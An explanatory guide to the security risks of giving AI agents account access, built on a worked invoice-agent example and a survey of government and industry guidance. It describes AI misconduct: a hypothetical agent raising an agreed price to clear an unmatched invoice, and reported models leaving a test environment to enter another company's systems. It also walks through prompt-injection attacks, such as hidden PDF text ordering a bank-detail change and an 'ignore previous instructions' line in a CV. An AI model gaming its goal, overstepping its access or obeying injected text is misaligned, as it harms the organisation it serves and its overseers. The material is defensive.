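# Security guidance on giving AI agents access to sensitive data and accounts

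## What is an AI agent, and why is its access to accounts a security problem?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent can also search a mailbox, update a record, run code or place an order, and it needs access to the account where it does each of these.

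An AI agent's access to accounts worries security agencies because text from strangers can steer a language model in ways that do not work on ordinary software, and because models sometimes achieve a goal in ways nobody wanted. In both cases, the agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do.

A short official definition comes from NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for comments by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An agent system, in its terms, consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US give a fuller list of parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint document of 1 May 2026 known as the Five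 Eyes guidance after the intelligence alliance of those countries. Leaving out some detail, the parts are these:

- The model interprets the task and picks the next step.
- Tools are the programs the model can call on, such as a search function, an email client or a link to a bank.
- Data sources supply information from outside, for instance web pages, documents or a customer database.
- Memory keeps notes from earlier steps and earlier tasks.
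- Permissions determine what the surrounding systems will let the agent see and do.

The model only produces text. When it writes a request to look up a supplier, for example, the scaffolding software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. By then, that text may contain the developer's instructions, the user's request, several database records and the full contents of a dozen emails, one after another.

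In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) contrasted systems that mainly generate information for people to review with agents that make decisions, enter company systems and act there. A person can read and discard an ordinary chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have sent a mistaken email before anyone reads it. NIST likewise asked only about systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside the system itself, which excluded ordinary chatbots. A chat assistant that can search its user's mailbox and send replies is therefore an agent, whatever the product is called.

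### An agent that handles invoices

Take a mid-sized company that receives a few hundred invoices a month. It sets up an agent that reads the invoice mailbox, checks each invoice against a database of suppliers, and prepares the payment in the company's online banking. A clerk in the finance department releases the payments at the end of the day. The agent's access, as the company first sets it up, looks like this:

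| Account | The agent can read | The agent can change | The agent can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Every message and attachment, from any sender | Folders and labels | Replies to suppliers and others |
| Supplier database | Names, addresses, bank details, agreed prices | Any field in a supplier's record | Nothing |
| Online banking | Balances and past payments | Draft payments | Drafts to the clerk for release |

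A junior employee in the same job would have much the same access, and nobody would find it alarming. But two details matter here. Anyone can write to the mailbox, and the agent can edit the bank details that it, and later the clerk, will check a payment against.

### Manipulation and unintended behaviour

This agent can go wrong in two ways. Someone can manipulate it to serve their own ends, or it can pursue its task in a way the company never wanted, without any attacker involved. In its request, NIST distinguishes hostile data and deliberately planted backdoors (hidden triggers inside a model) from the risk that an uncompromised model still threatens the secrecy, accuracy or availability of a company's systems.

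The Five Eyes guidance gives an example of the unintended kind. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because updates require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The invoice agent could do something similar. Suppose the company instructs it to leave no invoice unmatched by Friday, and one invoice comes in above the agreed price. The agent could ask the supplier about the difference or flag it to the clerk, but it could also make the figures match by raising the agreed price in the database.

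In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that an agent has no common sense and "may interpret instructions and goals in literal or unexpected ways", according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the agency attributes the problem partly to poorly defined goals. Clear goals help, but they cannot prevent it entirely, since no instruction lists every forbidden shortcut.

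Such behaviour has occurred in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's July notice concerned OpenAI models that left their intended environment during a test of their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in pursuit of the test's goal. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and the task was very different from office work such as managing an invoice mailbox. The case therefore shows that a model can overstep in this way, but it is little evidence of how often an office agent would. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, concluded from this and similar incidents that detecting the problem afterwards will not be enough.

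The distinction matters when a company chooses its protections. A filter that looks for hostile emails would not have prevented the altered price, because no email was hostile. Better-written instructions do little against a fraudster who supplies his own. Limiting what the agent can change helps protect against both problems.

### Prompt injection

The best-known way to manipulate an agent is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit body that catalogues common software weaknesses, ranks it first among the attacks on applications built on language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, traces it to a habit of developers. They join their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then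 treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. His example is a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the system may do so.

The attack on the invoice agent needs no password. A fraudster sends a PDF invoice in the name of a real supplier. He adds white text on a white background at the foot of the page, stating that the supplier has changed banks, that the assistant must update the record to the account number below, and that payment is due today. A person who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent's software extracts all the text, visible or not, and adds it to the working text below the company's instructions.

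If the model treats that sentence as if the company had written it, it uses the database tool to replace the supplier's bank details, then drafts a payment that matches the altered record. The clerk checks the draft against that record, finds no discrepancy and releases the money.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, web page or shared document, without ever talking to the agent directly. The Five Eyes guidance describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

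Fraudsters also send human clerks letters about changed bank details, and some succeed. But a clerk reads such a letter as a claim by the supplier, which she can doubt and check by telephone. There is no guarantee that a language model will treat the letter as a claim rather than an instruction.

### Why a database can be fixed and a language model perhaps cannot

David C argues in his post that engineers make a dangerous mistake when they take prompt injection for a new form of an old problem with a known fix, as they often do when they first hear about it.

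The old problem is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the company has a web page where staff search for a supplier by name, and the program behind it builds its command by pasting the typed name between quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Miller'`

Now someone types `x' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database runs the rest of the input as part of the command instead of treating it as data. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every supplier.

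The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the typed text separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the text, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a name to search for. This works because a database separates instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or compares.

David C then argues that a language model has no such categories. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, predicts the most likely next one, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. The company's instructions and the fraudster's white lettering are both just earlier tokens. A developer therefore cannot guarantee that the model will treat the invoice only as an invoice. Adding a label such as "the following text is data" does not guarantee it either, because the label is also just tokens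 in the sequence.

Researchers have tried to counter prompt injection by detecting attempts, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and marking untrusted text. David C thinks these measures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. They can make an attack harder, and he recommends some of them, but they do not separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does in SQL. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully eliminated as SQL injection can be.

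His argument is based on how language models work, and he doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. It supports the conclusion that a company cannot count on a guarantee from the model, but it doesn't show that every attack succeeds or that defences are useless. The argument would also weaken if developers built a model that handled instructions and data through separate channels, though none of the approaches he lists does so. It applies only to the model, and the ordinary software around the model can still enforce firm rules.

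He also notes that attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, that the attacks peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of data leaks before safer defaults made them rare. By then SQL had become a core part of many websites. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't take prompt injection into account.

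### The confused deputy and the blast radius

Instead of the comparison with SQL, David C suggests the confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The Five Eyes guidance describes a scenario similar to the invoice example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The records show a trusted agent doing its work, which delays discovery.

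The person giving the orders may also be an employee. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the employee's do not. Both scenarios are hypothetical.

Conventional software can address this problem by checking the rights of whoever made a request, as well as its own, before it acts. This check is difficult for an agent because, as David C described, the model cannot reliably tell who made the request. It receives the white sentence on the invoice and the company's standing instructions as one text. He therefore calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy and advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix.

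Reducing the impact starts with least privilege, the long-standing principle of granting only the access a task needs. The Five Eyes guidance gives two typical breaches, a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The invoice agent also breaches the principle, because it can change suppliers' bank details when it only needs to read them. If the company removes the right to change them, the model may still follow the hidden sentence, but its attempt to alter the record will fail. If the payment software also rejects any account number that is not in the database, the money cannot go to the fraudster's account. Neither rule depends on the model's judgement, which is why David C puts such deterministic safeguards ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

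An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or expose if it failed or if someone took it over. If the company had lent the agent the finance manager's own login to save trouble, the same white sentence could have led it to release payments and email out the manager's private correspondence. In a May 2026 post, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC warned that a single failure by an over-privileged agent can quickly become a serious incident.

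An agent's access also includes the credentials it can use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists the ones the agency counts: API keys, which identify a program to an online service; OAuth grants, which let an application act in a user's account on another service; SSH keys, which give access to remote computers; and sessions that are already logged in. Access to a mailbox can also open other accounts, since many services send password-reset links by email.

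Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A conventional payment program uses its access only in the ways its code sets out. An agent can combine its tools in any order, so the company has to judge each permission by the worst use anyone could make of it. David C similarly argues that once an agent can call tools, an injection has the same impact as handing those tools directly to the attacker. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that respondents to NIST's call widely agreed that basic cybersecurity practice still applies to agents but needs adapting.

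David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista the rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule can be awkward to apply. A stranger who emails an invoice only has the right to submit it, so, taken literally, the rule bars an agent that has just read the email from touching the bank, which is what the company wanted it to do. Even with the narrowest permissions that let it do its job, the invoice agent reads strangers' mail and drafts payments, so some risk remains. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

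## Who issues the guidance, and does anyone have to follow it?

National cyber agencies, standards bodies and OWASP have all published advice on AI agents since late 2025. None of these documents is law, so ignoring one does not in itself break any rule. But a customer can write the advice into a contract, an insurer can ask about the measures it recommends, and a court can consider it when deciding whether a company was careless.

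### The national cyber agencies

Six agencies wrote the Five Eyes guidance of 1 May 2026 for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. They are the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA).

Each part of the Five Eyes guidance also begins with a note on who should read it. The advice on design is mostly for developers, the advice on building and testing is for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and daily operation is for vendors and operators. The agencies suggest that operators, such as the company with the invoice agent, also look at the developers' parts when they choose a product.

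The agencies recommend the measures in the guidance but do not require anyone to adopt them. In its announcement, CISA (2026) told organisations to "read and implement" the guidance, while the NSA only encouraged them to review it and adopt its measures, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*. In a disclaimer at the end of the guidance, the agencies state that the material is not legal advice and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. An open licence lets any company copy the text into its own policies if it credits the source.

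The UK's NCSC has published three posts of its own that bear on agents:

- David C's post of December 2025 explains prompt injection, mainly to people who build software on language models.
- The post of 15 May 2026, which New Business reprinted, is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents.
- The interim advice of 20 August 2026 is for people who design and run the environments in which agents work.

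The May post summarises the Five Eyes guidance, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* noted, so advice that appears in both counts as one opinion.

The NCSC, by contrast, based its August advice on its own research. The advice followed a July assessment in which government-backed researchers counted 19 cases, across 10 test runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It is meant for designers and operators in businesses of every size and in the public sector, according to *Cyber roundup* (2026) from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales.

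The NCSC called this advice interim because it is working with partners on formal guidance to replace it. It does not appear to have published that guidance by early December 2026, so the August post is still its latest advice for a company that wants to give an agent access to its own accounts. Its newer advice covers other problems. In September it advised security teams on using agents to defend their own networks, as ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reported. On 24 November it published eight steps against criminals who attack with agents, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists.

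### OWASP, ETSI and Singapore

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The list covers risks particular to agents, with measures against each, and is separate from the one that ranks prompt injection first. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, addresses builders, defenders and organisations that adopt agents. OWASP cannot require anyone to follow the list, so it tries to attract companies with an "adoption challenge" that offers recognition and certification.

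OWASP says that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to its earlier catalogue of agent threats or build it into their products. If that is right, some customers already get part of the advice through software they buy, without having read it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OWASP has since added a maturity framework for agent security. Organisations generally use such frameworks to rate how developed their practices are.

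EN 304 223, a formal technical standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline security requirements for all kinds of AI models and systems. The NCSC's May post cites it as covering agents too. Like other ETSI standards, it is voluntary, but a buyer can cite it in a contract and check a product against each requirement, which is harder to do with a blog post.

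Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is also voluntary, and it addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

### NIST's programme for agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: industry-led standards that the US promotes in international bodies, open protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, and research on agent security and identity. NIST intends to coordinate companies rather than give them orders.

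Most of what NIST has published on agents so far consists of questions, drafts and principles. The request for information on security closed on 9 March. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds worked examples of security technology, also asked for input in a draft concept paper of 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It asked how an agent should prove its identity to other systems, and how those systems should decide what it may do.

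NIST turned more than 600 responses into ten design principles. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets them out. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. A company applying the principles today may find that no product supports all of them. NIST plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a detailed practice guide.

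The control overlays are at an earlier stage. NIST's publication SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as rules for accounts and logs, and an overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit one type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. NIST opened the project to comment in August 2025, and the project page, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both agent overlays only as proposed use cases.

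The only outline available, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. It assumes that the organisation has already put in place NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. If NIST makes the same assumption for agents, a small firm could not start with the overlay, because it would lack those controls. US federal agencies, by contrast, already have to choose controls for their own systems from SP 800-53, so an agent overlay could carry more weight with them than any other document described here.

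Newer US documents use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to do so. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is an AI agent, and the term does not imply abilities beyond a human's. Older documents keep their original wording.

The change explains the title of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

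The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. In the invoice example, an agent that raised an agreed price to clear a mismatch might cause a control incident. Changing a supplier's bank details because of hidden text in a PDF would not count as one, although the company could lose more money. The October practices therefore mainly address unintended behaviour, and a company worried about prompt injection needs the other documents.

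The NSA and CISA helped write the Five Eyes guidance five months before the practices appeared. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, overlooks that guidance when it calls the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, but its instructions are for the organisation running the agent, and the practices include no procedure for a company whose systems someone else's agent has entered.

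NIST has also released a new draft of its vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), dated 9 November. The draft defines terms and describes ways to reduce attacks. It is meant to inform later standards and is not one of the promised overlays.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Main readers | Form | Legal force |
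|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection post | NCSC | December 2025 | Developers | Blog post | None |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | 9 December 2025 | Builders, defenders, adopters | List of ten risks | None |
| Model governance framework | Singapore | January 2026 | Organisations deploying agents | Framework | None, voluntary |
| Five Eyes guidance | Six cyber agencies | 1 May 2026 | Developers, vendors, operators | 28 pages | None, authors disclaim liability |
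| Post on careful adoption | NCSC | 15 May 2026 | Anyone building or running agents | Blog post | None |
| Interim advice | NCSC | 20 August 2026 | Designers and operators of agent environments | Blog post | None, formal guidance to replace it |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | In force by May 2026 | Organisations that build or run AI systems | Formal standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
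| Key practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | 16 October 2026 | Organisations training or testing advanced agents | Ten practices | None, voluntary |
| Agent identity principles | NIST | 27 October 2026 | Agencies, companies, standards bodies | Blog post | None, practice guide to follow |
| Control overlays for agents | NIST | Unpublished | Organisations using agents | Planned | None yet |

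### Developers, buyers and individuals

Some of these documents seem to contradict each other because they are written for different readers. In May, the NSA and CISA joined in advising ordinary organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In October, the same two agencies published practices for agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, but these are meant for laboratories, which have to run powerful agents to find out what they do.

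The NCSC's posts differ in a similar way. In May the agency asked readers to consider whether a process needs AI at all, a question for whoever decides on the purchase. The August advice is for engineers building the systems around an agent that somebody has already decided to run. Much of it is of little direct use to a company that rents a finished product, because the vendor controls those systems.

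In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the consultant Carl Heaton (2026) turns the NCSC's August advice into questions that small firms can ask a supplier. The buyer asks how much of the internet the agent can reach, whose identity it uses and whether it can have its own, what the supplier logs and whether the customer can see those logs, and how to switch the agent off. A buyer can ask these questions without an engineer but may need one to judge the answers. Heaton's title overstates the status of the advice, since the NCSC issued recommendations and called them provisional.

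None of the documents in the table is mainly for private individuals who give an assistant access to their own email. NIST's identity principles cover consumer services, but are meant for the people who design them. Individuals can apply the general idea of limiting access, but only as far as the product's settings allow.

### How voluntary advice gains force

A contract is the most direct way to make the guidance binding. If the company buying the invoice agent requires in the contract that the agent have its own identity, a vendor that lets it use an employee's login is in breach, and the company can bring a claim whether or not a public authority acts. National Law Review recommends agreeing with the vendor on who pays when an agent does something unauthorised, how the vendor handles identity and permissions, who may read the logs, and how quickly the customer can end the agent's access.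 Agreements signed before agents became important may cover none of these.

Buyers already make some demands of this kind. By early 2026, requests for proposals increasingly asked for support for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to data and tools, according to the same article. This shows that buyers can spread a voluntary standard, but it reveals little about security, because their aim was to avoid depending on one vendor. A small firm has less room to negotiate than a bank and may have to choose among products whose terms it cannot change.

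Large buyers can also require a certificate from every supplier. ICAEW reports that the UK government is encouraging large organisations to demand Cyber Essentials, a basic security certification, across their supply chains. Cyber Essentials is not specific to agents. Professional Security reported that the non-profit body CREST has launched a standard and accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems. A buyer could therefore insist on an accredited tester.

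A certificate does not prevent every breach. Beacon, which provides a customer database used by more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, had the stricter Cyber Essentials Plus and an international security certification. In August 2026 it disclosed that someone had used compromised credentials to enter its systems and had probably copied the whole database.

NIST's voluntary guidance has become a purchasing requirement before. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework as a voluntary document in January 2023. According to National Law Review, within 18 months the framework had appeared in executive orders, state AI laws and federal procurement requirements, and federal contractors had to show in their bids that they followed it. The article, written by a lawyer, predicts the same course for NIST's work on agents, with effects on questionnaires and lawsuits by 2027, but it bases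 this on one precedent. NIST would also have to finish the documents first, and as of early December it had not finished the agent overlays or the identity practice guide.

Insurers ask on their application forms which security measures a company uses, and they use the answers to help decide whether to offer cover. A company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the firm had said it required a second proof of identity at login, when it used one only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case did not involve AI agents, but an insurer could ask about an agent's permissions in the same way.

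Courts can also give the advice weight when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible company would take in the same position. In the US and the UK, a company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care may have to pay damages, even if no statute required the precaution it omitted. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No law required the radios, and most tug owners did not supply them.

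If the invoice agent emailed a supplier's confidential prices to a stranger and the supplier sued, the supplier's lawyer could cite the Five Eyes guidance to show that six agencies had warned against broad access and that the company could easily have known. The company could reply that the document was general advice, included a disclaimer of any legal purpose, and didn't fit a firm of its size. Following the guidance would help the company's defence but wouldn't guarantee that it wins.

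In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent had violated the rules on the headers software uses to identify itself to websites. A National Law Review article cites the suit as a sign that agent identity needs standards. As the article describes it, Amazon's complaint does not depend on any of the guidance in the table.

Parliament may make some duties binding in the UK. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the security rules for operators of essential services and extend them to critical suppliers. It was at committee stage in the House of Lords in August 2026, and ICAEW expected it to become law by the end of the year. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that the government has said it will consider strengthening the bill and its regulations against AI systems that evade human oversight.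 Such a change would reach hospitals and utilities first. An ordinary company that uses an AI agent to handle invoices would probably still be working from voluntary advice, its contracts and the general law of negligence.

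## Which tasks and accounts should an agent be kept away from?

The Five Eyes guidance is the strictest. Its six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent, which reads suppliers' bank details and drafts payments. Other bodies would allow such an agent under certain conditions, but none accepts broad access.

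### How strict is the low-risk rule?

The agencies do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", but they recommend that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They describe suitable work as repetitive and well defined. Even for such work, they want organisations to consider simplifying or dropping the process instead, which may carry less risk than using an agent.

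Later parts of the Five Eyes guidance nevertheless cover much riskier work. They recommend that a person approve any high-impact action beforehand, and that the agent receive the credentials for it only when it needs them. For high-stakes actions, several agents should agree before a person approves. Operators should keep high-risk agents in separate domains. An organisation that stuck to low-risk tasks would seem to have little use for most of these measures.

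The controls may be there partly in case an agent with a harmless task comes across a harmful action. For example, an agent that only sorts invoices may have a mailbox permission that also lets it delete them. The agencies do ask for mechanisms that stop agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to higher-risk ones by themselves. But this doesn't explain the advice to separate high-risk agents, which applies only if somebody is running them.

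The agencies may also have been thinking of organisations that will go ahead regardless. They note at the start that agents already support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. However, the text does not limit the low-risk rule to organisations new to agents.

Judging by most of the text, the agencies mean low-risk tasks as a starting point. They recommend phased deployment "with progressively increasing access and autonomy", and they conclude that organisations should begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks. They also advise caution "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". But the introduction uses the word "only" and gives no end date. The Australian agency repeated the rule for individuals in August 2026 and gave no sign of relaxing it.

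A company can reasonably take the low-risk rule as its default and require a justification for any step beyond it. The ban on broad access leaves less room for exceptions, because the agencies wrote "never" and none of the stages they describe ends in unrestricted access.

### Can the organisation control the agent?

The NCSC's May post, which New Business reprinted, added that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The low-risk rule is about the task, but this test is mainly about the organisation, so the same invoice agent could pass at one company and fail at another. A company could pass if its staff can see every change the agent makes and cut off its access to the bank within a minute. A company that rents the agent as a finished service and sees only the draft payments would fail on monitoring.

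A workable meaning of "understand" is that the company knows which accounts the agent can reach, what it can do in each, and what would happen if the agent misunderstood its task or someone manipulated it. The NCSC asks organisations to think through those same failures. Requiring the company to explain why the model chose a particular step would rule out every agent, since the NCSC calls the inner workings of advanced models notoriously difficult to interpret and expects agents to be harder still.

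Containment is the hard part for the invoice agent. The company can switch the agent off at any time, but it may not recover money that has already left the account, so it has to stop a wrong payment before the clerk releases it.

The NCSC also wants an organisation to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Those people need the power and the incentive to intervene. In a small finance department, one clerk may hold all five roles. If her manager judges her on whether every invoice is paid by Friday, she has a reason not to stop the agent before then.

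The low-risk rule still applies alongside the test, and the same post repeats it. But in its interim advice of August, the agency plainly expected some organisations to go beyond low-risk uses. Turner reports that it distinguished agents that only make suggestions from agents that work in live systems with little or no human intervention, and that it recommended human oversight and technical controls for higher-risk uses. It also advised organisations to write down what is inside and outside an agent's scope, including "red lines" it must not cross. For the invoice agent, obvious red lines would be changing a supplier's bank details and releasing a payment.

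### Least agency and Singapore's risk factors

According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's principle of least agency means granting an agent only the autonomy it needs to perform safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege, which limits what the agent can access.

Two agents with identical permissions satisfy least privilege to the same degree, but one can have far more agency than the other. For example, a company could build two invoice agents with the same permissions. The first follows a fixed procedure in which it reads the invoice, finds the order number, compares the price, and then either drafts the payment or refers the invoice to the clerk. The second is told to clear all invoices by Friday and works out the steps itself, so it could take shortcuts such as raising the agreed price.

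Because the principle sets autonomy relative to the task, a company that hands an agent its whole finance function could argue that the task requires a great deal of autonomy. Only the words "safe, bounded" limit this argument, and people can disagree about what is safe.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, revised in May and June), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more help with that judgement. IMDA does not exclude sensitive tasks. It advises organisations to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits, and to bear in mind that some tasks suit conventional software better. It lists factors that raise or lower the risk and illustrates each with a pair of cases. The last column below applies some of these factors to the invoice agent as the company first set it up.

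| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions | Prepares payments |
| Sensitive data | Sees public information only | Needs customers' personal data | Sees bank details and agreed prices |
| Scope of action | Reads a database | Changes a database | Can change any field in a supplier's record |
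| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation | Can undo drafts, cannot recall emails |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Uses its own judgement | Depends on its instructions |
| Exposure to outsiders | Uses a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web | Reads email from anyone |

The agent falls on the riskier side in most rows, but the company can change several of them by removing a permission or fixing the procedure. IMDA doesn't weight the factors, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same agent. It also accepts that some risk will remain after every precaution, and leaves the organisation to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

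Reversibility alone may not account for the harm from disclosing data. An agent that can only read a medical record cannot damage it, but if the agent discloses the record to a stranger, nobody can take the disclosure back. IMDA deals with this by counting access to sensitive data as a separate factor.

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used a similar method when it replaced its IT helpdesk software with its own agent. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The scores produced three tiers:

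- For 60% of requests, such as password resets and status inquiries, the agent acts once the person who made the request confirms its proposal. A reviewer later audits a sample.
- For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and suggests a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to people's permissions.

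The lowest tier is debatable. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but someone who tricked the agent into resetting a colleague's password could read that colleague's mail before anyone undid the reset.

The banking group OCBC gives an agent more sensitive data. Its private bank uses the agent to read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. The low-risk rule, taken literally, would forbid this, because the data are among the most sensitive a bank holds. OCBC instead limits what the agent can do with them. The agent starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, performs narrow tasks such as extraction and drafting, and makes no decisions about clients. Staff check the memo and give final approval.

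Both cases come from the companies themselves, so they show what two organisations consider acceptable but provide little evidence of whether the limits would hold against a determined attacker.

IMDA is stricter about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as Telegram. IMDA notes that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls. It advises organisations not to use OpenClaw in its default form in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and not to install it on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. This advice is close to the Five Eyes rule.

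### Blocking a whole type of tool

The research and advisory firm Gartner recommended in December 2025 that companies block AI browsers altogether. These browsers have a built-in assistant that can read pages and carry out tasks on websites. The assistant is hard to confine to one task because it may be able to use any site where the employee is logged in.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons for wanting companies to block AI browsers, including indirect prompt injection, credentials stolen after a visit to a phishing site, sensitive data passing to the AI company's servers, and costly errors such as booking the wrong flight. Gartner also worried that employees would have the assistant complete their compulsory security training. Its analysts thought the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. They wanted the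 block to last until companies could manage the risks, and thought organisations with a low risk tolerance might need it for longer.

Alger (2025) quotes the recommendation that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Alger also cites Lionel Litty of the security company Menlo Security, who agreed that there was good reason for caution but proposed instead limiting the sites an AI browser can reach and strictly controlling the data that leaves through it.

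Critics doubted that a ban on AI browsers could last. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable, and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser. Thurrott's *Gartner* noted that Microsoft's Edge already fitted Gartner's definition of an AI browser and that Google was adding similar features to Chrome. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban a mistake that treats the symptom instead of the disease.

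The objection about Edge and Chrome is more serious. A company can block a new product by name, but the same function may arrive in an update to the browser everyone already uses. The company would then have to switch off the feature, if the developer allows that, or keep important accounts out of the browser where the assistant runs. A block still gives the company time and spares employees from judging which pages are safe.

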